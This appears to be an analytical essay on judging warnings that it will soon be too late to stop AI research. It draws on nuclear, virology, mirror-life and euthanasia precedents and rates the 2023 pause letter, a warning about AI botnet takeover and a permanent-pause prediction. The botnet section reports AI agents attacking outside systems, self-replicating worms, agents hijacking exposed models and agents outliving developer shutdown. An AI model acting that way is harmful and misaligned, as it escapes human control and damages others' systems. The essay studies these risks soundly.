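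By 1940 Szilard had more success. American journals began to hold back papers, and Enrico Fermi agreed not to publish a measurement showing that pure graphite would work in a reactor. German scientists tested graphite that was probably impure and turned to heavy water, which was scarce. Historians disagree about how much this slowed them. Secrecy also had an unintended effect. In 1942 the Soviet physicist Georgy Flyorov noticed that Western journals had stopped publishing research on uranium, concluded that the Americans were working on a bomb, and wrote to Stalin.

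What happened next is one of history's better examples of momentum. Many scientists had joined the American project because they feared that Hitler would get the bomb first. By the end of 1944 the Allies had good evidence that he wouldn't. Joseph Rotblat left the project, but hardly anyone followed him, and the work continued to the bombing of Hiroshima in August 1945. The original reason for the first step had disappeared without stopping the later ones. (There was by then another reason, the war with Japan, so momentum doesn't explain everything.)

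Nuclear weapons spread less than people feared. In 1963 President Kennedy warned that there might be 15 to 25 nuclear powers in the 1970s. The Non-Proliferation Treaty, which came into force in 1970, lets five countries keep their weapons and forbids other members to acquire any, with inspections of their nuclear facilities. Four countries outside the treaty now have nuclear weapons, including North Korea, which joined and then left. Other things also held the number down, above all American promises to defend allies that might otherwise have built their own weapons. Governments with strong reasons to want nuclear weapons often decided against them.

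The nuclear precedents support an agreement between governments on AI more than a promise by scientists. Szilard's campaign to keep fission research secret depended on everybody's silence and failed as soon as one team published. The nuclear treaty depends on materials that are hard to make and fairly hard to hide. AI chips are also hard to make, but inspectors would have a harder job because the computing power needed to reach a given level of AI performance has halved about every eight months, while the plutonium needed for a bomb has not fallen at anything like that rate.

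The treaty also came after Hiroshima, so people had seen what they were trying to prevent, and most countries had not yet built anything they would have to give up. An AI treaty negotiated before any disaster would lack the motive that Hiroshima provided, and one negotiated afterwards might come too late.

### Dangerous viruses and mirror bacteria

In 2011 two teams announced that they had altered the H5N1 bird flu virus so that it could spread through the air between ferrets, which catch flu much as people do. They hoped to learn which mutations to watch for in nature. Critics feared that a laboratory accident could start the pandemic the research was meant to prevent. This kind of work, which gives a virus new abilities, is called gain-of-function research.

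In January 2012, flu researchers agreed to a voluntary 60-day pause that lasted about a year. This is a small example of the extensions Barnett predicts for AI, although the work did resume. In October 2014, after several accidents at government laboratories, the United States stopped funding experiments that might make influenza, SARS or MERS viruses more dangerous. In December 2017 it replaced this pause with a special review, which examined only a handful of projects in the following years. After the Covid pandemic, whose origin is still disputed, the government wrote stricter rules, and in May 2025 President Trump ordered a new pause on federal funding for such dangerous work.

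This history can support either side's slippery-slope argument. The first pause gave way to a lenient review, which suggests that restrictions wear off, but a broader pause followed, which suggests that one restriction makes the next easier. The simplest explanation may be that the government was reacting to events, since it tightened its rules after accidents and a pandemic. If so, the first pause may have had little effect on the later one in either direction. The first pause also applied only to US government funding. An AI pause that worked the same way would miss nearly all the important developers, because companies pay for frontier models themselves.

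Mirror life is a rarer case, in which scientists called for a halt well before anyone could create the dangerous organism. The molecules of living things come in left- and right-handed forms, and all known life uses the same handedness for each main type. A mirror bacterium would use the opposite forms. In December 2024, 38 scientists, including some who had been working towards mirror cells, warned in *Science* that immune systems might fail to recognise such a bacterium and that its natural predators might be unable to attack it. It could then spread through people, animals and plants. They recommended that nobody create one unless compelling evidence showed that it would be safe.

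They thought mirror bacteria were at least a decade away, so the recommendation required researchers to give up very little. It also allowed most of the useful research to continue, since mirror-image molecules may make good medicines and can be produced without a living mirror cell. Scientists still disagree about where to stop, and in particular about whether to allow a mirror ribosome. Ribosomes make a cell's proteins, and a mirror version would help drug makers but would also be a large step towards a mirror cell.

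Campaigners for an AI halt can reasonably cite mirror life as a model, because that halt came early, was narrow, and was led by people who understood the work. It is mostly too late to halt AI in the same way, since companies have already invested enormous sums and the useful product is hard to separate from the dangerous one.

### Euthanasia

Unlike the other cases, euthanasia has decades of data on whether the predicted slide happened. Opponents of legal euthanasia have long predicted that letting doctors kill patients on request will lead them to kill patients who haven't asked. Researchers in the Netherlands and in Flanders, the Dutch-speaking part of Belgium, have studied this by sampling death certificates and sending the doctors anonymous questionnaires. Euthanasia laws took effect in both the Netherlands and Belgium in 2002.

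| Share of all deaths | Netherlands, 1990 | Netherlands, 2015 | Flanders, 1998 | Flanders, 2013 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Euthanasia at the patient's request | 1.7% | 4.5% | 1.1% | 4.6% |
| Doctor ended life without an explicit request | 0.8% | 0.3% | 3.2% | 1.7% |

Euthanasia became much more common in the Netherlands, while the practice opponents had predicted, doctors ending lives without an explicit request, became rarer. That decline is hard to reconcile with a strong slippery slope, though it doesn't prove that legalisation prevented anything. Dutch courts had tolerated euthanasia long before 2002, so the 1990 figures don't show what happened before it was tolerated. Doctors also increasingly sedated dying patients until death, which may have replaced some of the earlier cases. A European survey of deaths in 2001 and 2002 found that doctors in Denmark, where euthanasia was illegal,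 ended lives without an explicit request about as often as Dutch doctors did.

Other opponents of assisted dying predicted that the law would expand to cover more people, and they have a better case. In 2014, Belgium removed its age limit for terminally ill children who understand what they are asking for. Canada expanded its law faster. Before its Supreme Court struck down the ban on assisted dying in 2015, the government warned of a slippery slope and submitted evidence about controversial Belgian cases. The judges replied that their ruling did not cover cases such as minors or people with psychiatric disorders.

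Canada's 2016 assisted-dying law required that a patient's natural death be reasonably foreseeable. A Quebec judge struck down that requirement in 2019, and Parliament dropped it in 2021. The new law was also due to cover people whose only condition was a mental illness, starting in 2023, but Parliament postponed this to 2024 and then to March 2027. Assisted deaths rose from about 1,000 in the last half of 2016 to 16,499 in 2024, or roughly one death in twenty. Only about 4% of the people who died this way in 2024 were not approaching a natural death.

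People read these figures in opposite ways partly because they are testing different predictions. The Dutch surveys can reassure people who feared killing without consent, while Canada's record can seem to confirm the fears of people who expected wider eligibility. The rising totals are weak evidence either way, because use of a new legal option would grow for a while even without a slippery slope.

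They also disagree about whether the outcome is bad. Supporters of the Canadian change say that Parliament corrected an unfair rule that required a person in unbearable pain to be dying as well. Opponents, including many disabled people, say that the state now offers death to people who need better care. More data can't settle this disagreement. Douglas's objection applies here, because Canadians approved the later steps after living with the earlier ones. Their approval is some evidence that the later steps were acceptable, unless the earlier ones had impaired their judgement.

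Canada's experience does count against one common reply to slippery-slope warnings, that the rule plainly excludes the next step. The judges drew a line in 2015, and within six years Canada had a law that would have crossed it. The reason for the first step also supported the next, as Rizzo and Whitman would expect. If suffering justifies an assisted death, it is difficult to explain why only the dying should qualify. An AI company that promises to automate coding but never the choice of research goals should be ready to explain why its reason for automating coding doesn't also apply to choosing goals.

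The resemblance to AI ends there, because legislators who widen euthanasia laws aren't racing anyone, and a later parliament can narrow the laws again. Oregon has required a prognosis of six months or less since 1997, although it has relaxed its waiting period and dropped its residency requirement.

### The cases that leave no trace

Euthanasia laws look like a slippery slope in Canada but not in Oregon, so a conclusion drawn from only one of them could be misleading. The same problem affects every example here. These cases are famous because something dramatic happened or because a campaigner found them useful, so counting how many ended badly is a poor way to estimate how often slippery slopes end badly.

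Successful warnings make the record even more misleading. Suppose that experts issue 100 warnings, half of them sound, and that heeding a sound warning always prevents the disaster. People heed 40 of the sound warnings and 10 of the mistaken ones, so disaster follows only the ten sound warnings they ignored. A historian who counts disasters will find that 10% of warnings came true, and one who sensibly looks only at the ignored warnings will get 20%, although 50% were sound. The better people are at recognising sound warnings, the less reliable warnings will look in retrospect.

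We can call the Asilomar warnings mistaken only because scientists later tested the danger directly. Nobody can test the warnings about SCoPEx that way, because critics feared a chain of decisions that people might have made if the balloon had flown. The historical record also can't include a slope that ended in human extinction, so the absence of such a case is not evidence that one is unlikely.

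It helps to choose a complete group of cases before looking at how they turned out. Callies's figure from the drug industry comes from such a group, but his South African example does not. Ten countries have built nuclear weapons, and all but South Africa have kept them. Only the United States has used them in war. Whether this history supports Callies depends on whether deployment corresponds to keeping the weapons or to using them in war. For AI, the closer match is probably keeping them, since a company that builds a powerful model usually puts it to work.

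## How to test a warning that it will soon be too late

Past cases give only a rough idea of how often warnings come true, so people have to examine each warning that it will soon be too late to stop AI research. The philosopher David Enoch doubts that they can do this reliably. In *Once You Start Using Slippery Slope Arguments* (2001), he uses a slippery-slope argument to conclude that people should give up such arguments altogether.

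### Can people tell good slopes from bad ones?

Enoch thinks slippery-slope arguments rely on a human weakness. We can see today that A is acceptable and Z is not, but we expect to lose sight of the difference, or to stop acting on it, once we have done A. Enoch expects us to be bad at keeping to the distinction between good and bad slippery-slope arguments too, so that if we allow ourselves the good ones, we will end up using the bad ones.

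According to a reader's outline of the article, on a question-and-answer page also called *Slippery Slope Arguments*, Enoch takes the large literature on flawed slippery-slope arguments as a sign that people are prone to making them. He also accepts that giving up slippery-slope arguments altogether means losing some sound ones, but he thinks we would still do better overall than we do now.

Fumagalli (2020) rejects this advice in *Slipping on slippery slope arguments*. Several kinds of mechanism produce slippery slopes in real life, so Fumagalli wants people to judge slippery-slope arguments case by case, and still expects whoever uses one to justify it. Corner and Hahn had already rejected Enoch's argument on conceptual and empirical grounds in *Evaluating the Meta-Slope*.

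Fumagalli's position is more convincing. Enoch fears that using good slippery-slope arguments will lead to many more bad ones, so he needs to show that the good ones contribute much to that increase. If every careful writer gave up these arguments, campaigners would probably keep using bad ones, and the main loss would be the good ones. Enoch's argument also fits AI rather poorly, since a company that automates its research because a rival has done so may see the danger clearly.

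Enoch is right, though, that people judge these arguments badly. LaFollette noticed that such arguments mostly persuade people who already dislike the first step. It therefore helps to write the questions down beforehand and to ask the same ones about every warning, whether or not you like it.

### How earlier warnings and forecasts turned out

Critics of regulation often complain that governments act on imaginary dangers. In *The precautionary principle and false alarms*, a chapter of a European Environment Agency report, Hansen and Tickner checked 88 cases that somebody had called false alarms, most of them taken from four earlier works. They counted a case as a false alarm only if regulators had acted against the suspected risk and scientists later had at least "high confidence" (67% or more) that the risk did not exist.

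Four of the 88 passed:

- In 1971 the US Department of Agriculture had farmers plant more corn, in case a blight returned. It didn't.
- In 1976 the US government tried to vaccinate the whole population against a swine flu epidemic that never came.
- From 1977 it required warning labels on saccharin, a sweetener that officials wrongly believed caused cancer in people.
- The Food and Drug Administration was long reluctant to allow food irradiation, which kills germs.

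About a third of the 88 cases turned out to be real dangers, and the science was still unsettled for another third. Hansen and Tickner conclude that the fear of false alarms is misplaced.

Four in 88 is only weak support for that conclusion, because a false warning counts as a false alarm only if governments acted on it. The claim that the measles-mumps-rubella vaccine causes autism was false, but it isn't one of the four because health agencies kept recommending the vaccine. The 2023 open letter on AI could never count either, since no government acted on it. The 88 cases are also ones that critics of regulation had called false alarms. They show that the critics often chose poor examples, but they can't be used to estimate how often warnings are wrong.

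*Regulatory False Positives* (Cox, 2007) criticized an earlier version of the study for calling risks "real" on weak grounds, such as treating deliberately cautious regulatory assumptions as true values. Correcting such errors could change the result greatly. With roughly 29 real dangers and 4 false alarms, about one in eight of these settled cases was a false alarm. If half of the 29 were actually harmless, more than half of the cases would be false alarms.

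Allan Mazur, a sociologist whose work supplied many of the 88 cases, looked for signs that separate true warnings from false alarms. His approach is more useful for readers who have to decide early, because he sought signs that are visible from the start of a controversy. With 30 to 50 years of hindsight, he considered where an alarm came from, what biases its main sponsors had and how the media covered it. His work can help readers judge today's warnings, but not with certainty.

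A warning can be worth acting on even when the rate of false alarms is high. About three in four American tornado warnings are false alarms, but going down to the basement is still sensible because it takes little effort. Stopping AI research would mean giving up much more, so it requires better evidence.

The 88 cases concern health and the environment, but AI forecasts now have a track record too. In October, Todd (2026) scored 18 months of AI forecasts in *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*. The table gives some of his examples.

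| Forecast | Who made it | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| 32% on FrontierMath, a test of very hard mathematics, by the end of 2026 | Todd | 94% by September 2026 |
| 23% on LiveCodeBench Pro, a programming test, by the end of 2026 | Todd | 53% by the end of 2025 |
| $90 billion in combined annualised revenue for OpenAI and Anthropic by the end of 2026 | Superforecasters | $100 billion by July 2026 |
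| AI solves a famous open problem in mathematics by about 2054 | AI researchers, in December 2024 | AI seems to have solved one in September 2026 |

Superforecasters and the public underestimated AI progress the most. AI experts did better but still underestimated it, while heads of AI companies slightly overestimated it. Todd suggests that if company heads said something would happen in six months, a good guess would have been six to eighteen months.

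The record is less lopsided for short forecasts. Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress?* reports that the median forecast for FrontierMath was 40% and the result was 40.7%. Forecasters did much worse on Cybench, a hacking test, where they guessed 20 percentage points too low.

This record mostly concerns what AI can do. Todd and most other forecasters correctly expected no large effects on economic output or employment by now. Someone who doubts that AI will soon be able to do something should therefore look at the record again, but it is little help in deciding whether a capable AI will do harm.

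### Nine questions to ask

The questions below work for warnings against AI research and for warnings against restricting it.

1. What exactly are the first step, the outcome and the date? Two people who disagree about AI should be able to agree on whether each has happened. Anthony Aguirre, who heads the Future of Life Institute, said that humanity had "about a year or two left to decide" whether to replace itself with machines, according to *2025 in AI predictions*. That is a deadline without an event. When the two years are up, nobody will be able to tell whether the decision is still open. The journalist Kevin Roose, quoted in the same collection, predicted that an AI company would claim to have created artificial general intelligence, probably in 2026 or 2027. That is easy to check.
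2. Is the first step itself the real objection? If so, that objection needs its own answer.
3. What drives each link, and what evidence shows the driver at work? "Competition" is only a label until someone can point to a company that relaxed a rule because of a rival.
4. What is the added risk?
5. Which observable sign would mark the point of no return? A sign that appears shortly beforehand is much more useful than one that appears afterwards.
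6. Which stopping points exist, and have people held similar ones? They must have held them when it was tempting not to. In 1976 one adviser suggested making the swine flu vaccine but storing it until there was a clearer sign of an epidemic. Other officials thought distribution would then take too long, and the minutes record no real discussion of the idea.
7. Do the analogies share the driver? Another theory behind the 1976 vaccinations was that major flu epidemics come every eleven years. There had been epidemics in 1946, 1957 and 1968, so one in 1977 seemed plausible. (Eleven years after 1968 is 1979.) Three dates and no known cause are a poor basis for a forecast.
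8. What does stopping cost, and does it start a slope of its own?
9. What finding would make the author withdraw the warning? If the author hasn't named one, propose one and see whether the author's supporters accept it.

The third and fourth questions matter most. A warning gives no reason to refuse a step if it has no driver or if the step adds no risk, however frightening the outcome. A bad answer to the second question embarrasses the author but doesn't show that the author is wrong.

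The answers lead to one of four ratings:

- Supported: every link has evidence behind it, and so does the claim that the first step adds risk.
- Partly supported: some important links have evidence, and the reader can name those that don't.
- Unsupported: a link the warning can't do without has no good evidence, or the evidence points the other way.
- Not yet testable: the evidence that would settle the matter can't exist yet, or the warning is too vague for any evidence to settle it.

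A warning often contains several claims, which can deserve different ratings. As Enoch might say, people will now argue about what counts as "important" instead, but that argument will at least be about a particular link.

### The open letter of March 2023

The letter's first step, training a system more powerful than GPT-4, is unusually precise. The signatories were less precise about the outcomes. They raised dangers ranging from propaganda and lost jobs to losing control of civilisation, but they gave no date for any of them and named no sign that would show people it had become too late.

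The letter did name a driver, a race between laboratories to build systems that even their makers could not reliably control. This part of the warning is supported, and the evidence for it is much better now than when the letter was published. No laboratory stopped, and Musk, who had signed the letter, launched his own AI company within months. OpenAI and Anthropic later cited competitors when they loosened their safety rules, and in 2026 AI agents attacked systems that nobody had asked them to attack.

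The evidence so far doesn't support the choice of GPT-4 as the place to stop. Companies have since trained many systems more powerful than GPT-4, and METR's reviewers thought the risk of catastrophic harm from misalignment in Anthropic's models was still low in July 2026. If companies can still stop today, GPT-4 was not the last chance. A six-month delay would also have removed little risk unless people had used the time to write and enforce the safety protocols the signatories wanted.

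The absence of a disaster so far doesn't make the letter a false alarm, because the signatories didn't predict one by 2026. We can't yet test whether the race will end in a loss of control, and because the letter gives no date, its warning could go indefinitely without being proved wrong. The signatories could have fixed this by promising to withdraw the warning if, say, independent evaluators with full access to the next three generations of models found no serious failure of control.

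Overall, the warning is partly supported. A reader in April 2023 should have rated it lower, because most of the evidence about companies' promises and misbehaving agents didn't exist yet.

### Could a swarm of AI agents take over the internet?

On 12 September 2026 Amodei worried that in 6 to 12 months a swarm like the one that attacked Hugging Face, but more capable, could take over the entire internet with a persistent botnet, a network of infected devices that someone controls remotely. He put the possible damage at hundreds of billions of dollars.

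The warning's dates are clear enough, from March to September 2027, but its outcome is vaguer. Sabin (2026) reported in *Anthropic's CEO thinks AI agents could hack the internet* that Numa Dhamani of the security company iVerify asked what "take over" means operationally. Dhamani thinks taking over the whole internet is nearly impossible because it runs on so many different networks and technologies. The word "could" also makes the warning hard to test, because if no takeover has happened by the end of September 2027, Amodei can still say that a swarm was capable of one and none happened to try.

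This warning only loosely fits the slippery-slope pattern, because a capable swarm could do the damage without any further decision by people. The questions still apply, but the links in the argument are mostly technical.

**Would agents attack?** Agents have already attacked Hugging Face, though sceptics point out that the attack began in a hacking test with the models' safety filters switched off. In *Worries about an AI internet takeover gain new urgency among doomsday scenarios* (Ortutay, 2026), Vishal Misra, a computer scientist at Columbia University, said that the agents did what their training had taught them to do and that the test environment was "extremely lax". Juan Andrés Guerrero-Saade, a security researcher who sits on an OpenAI advisory council, called it negligence. They may both be right, but a company can release a destructive swarm through negligence as easily as through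 bad luck. Their objection matters more for choosing a remedy than for judging the danger, since better test environments cost far less than slower research.

**Could the agents spread?** John Thickstun, a computer scientist at Cornell University, gave a sceptic's answer to the ninth question. He told Ortutay that the fear would feel more realistic if there were even theoretical evidence that a model could copy itself onto other systems. He thought a takeover was unrealistic because the best models need huge data centres just to run.

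In June, *Scientists just built a powerful AI computer worm* (Mogensen, 2026) reported that researchers had already built a prototype AI worm that learns as it spreads. *Small AI Models Could Soon Self-Replicate on IoT Devices, Anthropic Warns* (Kovacs, 2026) described experiments by Anthropic's red team, the staff who look for ways to attack systems. The team found that cheap TV boxes can run capable AI models, and warned that small models may soon spread across such devices on their own. That warning is still a forecast, and it comes from Amodei's own company. A model that fits on a TV box is also presumably much weaker than the ones that broke into Hugging Face. This evidence weakens Thickstun's objection, but the objection still applies to the most capable models.

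**Who pays for the computing power?** An ordinary botnet costs its owner very little because it runs on other people's devices. Rob T. Lee of the SANS Institute, which trains security staff, told Sabin that an AI swarm also needs a model and the computing power to run it. A company can cut off access to a commercial model. If attackers have downloaded an open model, nobody can take it away, but they still have to pay for computers to run it.

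Agents can also steal the resources they need. In October, Fadilpašić (2026) reported in *Rogue AI agent engages 'Skynet mode' to search the internet* on a malicious agent that looks for exposed language models to hijack and recruits other agents to mine cryptocurrency. This is apparently a criminal's tool, so it is no evidence that laboratories' models will misbehave, but it does show that a swarm might not need to pay for what it uses.

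**How large could the botnet get, and for how long?** Mirai, a botnet of cameras and other household devices, infected more than 65,000 devices on its first day in 2016 and had over 600,000 at its peak a few months later, according to 字母榜's *阿莫迪所说的“僵尸网络”到底有多恐怖？* (2026), an article on a Chinese news site. In March 2026 American, German and Canadian authorities acted against four botnets that together had infected over three million devices, a tiny fraction of the billions online. Authorities can evidently fight botnets, but they acted against these four only after the botnets had become very large.

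A swarm could do enormous damage by affecting only part of the internet. In 2024 a faulty update from one security firm grounded flights and disrupted hospitals around the world. Rahul Madduluri, a co-founder of the security company Doppel, told Sabin that swarms could cause many billions of dollars in damage today by compromising a few widely used software providers.

The evidence partly supports the warning. Agents have attacked outside systems, and there is some evidence of spreading and of stolen computing power. The claim about the entire internet is unsupported, because nobody has shown how a swarm would get from a few million devices to all of them. It is too early to test whether a very damaging swarm will appear by September 2027. If Todd's rule of thumb for company leaders applies, 6 to 12 months may mean anything up to three years. But the rule comes from forecasts of AI progress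 in general, and the forecasters in Epoch AI's survey underestimated progress most in hacking.

Aguirre told Ortutay that an AI running on hardware its developer doesn't control might have nobody left to unplug it. The sign that the point of no return has passed would therefore be an agent that keeps running elsewhere after its developer has shut down every known copy. Evaluators could test for this ability earlier by releasing agents on a large, isolated copy of ordinary networks. If the best agents of mid-2027 could not survive there for a week against ordinary defences, Amodei ought to withdraw or move the date.

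Even a partly supported warning can justify a modest precaution. By Todd's figures, Anthropic was earning about $65 billion a year in September, or $7.5 billion in six weeks. If a six-week delay lost a tenth of that, it would cost $750 million. Assuming the attack would do $300 billion of damage, the delay would be worth that cost, on average, if it lowered the chance of the attack by a quarter of a percentage point. The delay might achieve nothing if the swarm came from a different company.

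### A pause that never ends

Nobody can test Barnett's prediction that a pause would become permanent without defining "permanent" as something observable within a limited time. A workable definition might be that governments keep a worldwide pause in force for ten years after it was supposed to end. A test also needs a description of the first step, because a pause with an expiry date is very different from one that lasts until somebody proves AI safe.

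The evidence partly supports the claim that governments might extend a pause. Nobody knows how to prove that a powerful model is safe, and the flu researchers' pause, planned for 60 days, lasted about a year.

The later links are much weaker because competition would push countries to leave a worldwide pause. The flu researchers and the biologists of 1974 went back to work.

His best precedent is American nuclear power, where new construction almost stopped for decades. Hansen and Tickner examined that case because a critic of precaution, John Graham, had blamed the slowdown on fears that followed the 1979 accident at Three Mile Island. They point out that the decline began before the accident. By September 1974, electricity companies had delayed 57 of 191 planned or unfinished plants by a year or more. Fourteen months later, they had deferred 122 and cancelled nine. Borrowing had become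 expensive, and demand for electricity was growing more slowly than expected.

The early cancellations suggest that many companies had a financial reason to stop building nuclear plants, although strict rules may have helped make the plants expensive, especially later on, as Barnett could argue. AI companies have a financial reason to continue, since their revenue is growing, and faster than superforecasters expected. Nuclear power therefore shows that an industry can stall for decades, but it is a poor guide to what happens when companies and countries badly want to continue.

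Overall, the prediction of a permanent worldwide pause is unsupported. Pauses in other fields provide some evidence, and little of it favours the prediction. The case for rating it "not yet testable" instead is that no government has paused frontier AI research across even one country. The rating would change if several rival governments repeatedly renewed a pause after meeting the conditions they had set for ending it. Barnett's supporters should become less confident if a government lets an AI restriction expire on time while campaigners are still demanding an extension.

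A weak prediction can still be useful as advice. Supporters of a short pause give up very little by including an expiry date, and it makes the outcome Barnett fears less likely.

### Wording the result

Writers often reduce a partly supported warning to a simple verdict, because one link in the argument is easier to report than five. Supporters' usual mistake is to present the strongest link and let readers assume the rest. Opponents tend to refute the weakest link and call the whole warning debunked. The last column of the table gives wording that the present evidence supports.

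| Warning | Too strong | Too dismissive | Fair |
|---|---|---|---|
| The 2023 letter | "The signatories were right that we had to stop at GPT-4." | "Nothing happened, so it was a false alarm." | "The signatories were right about the race between laboratories. GPT-4 now looks too early as a place to stop, and nobody knows yet whether the race will end in a loss of control." |
| The botnet | "AI could control the whole internet by next September." | "Experts have debunked the botnet scare." | "AI agents have attacked outside systems, and they may soon be able to spread by themselves. They could do great damage, but nobody has shown how they would take over the entire internet." |
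| The permanent pause | "Any pause will turn into a ban." | "Pauses always end." | "Governments might well extend a pause. There is little reason to expect rival countries to keep renewing one for decades." |

The phrase "there is no evidence" needs particular care because it can mean that people looked and found nothing, or that nobody has looked. Hansen and Tickner found that in many unsettled cases, such as the long-term effects of mobile phones, critics had mistaken a lack of evidence of harm for evidence of safety. For the botnet, a writer could say that no public test has shown agents surviving for long on a defended network, and add whether anyone has run such a test.

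A rating should also have a date. These ratings are for early December 2026, and the botnet rating could be out of date by March.
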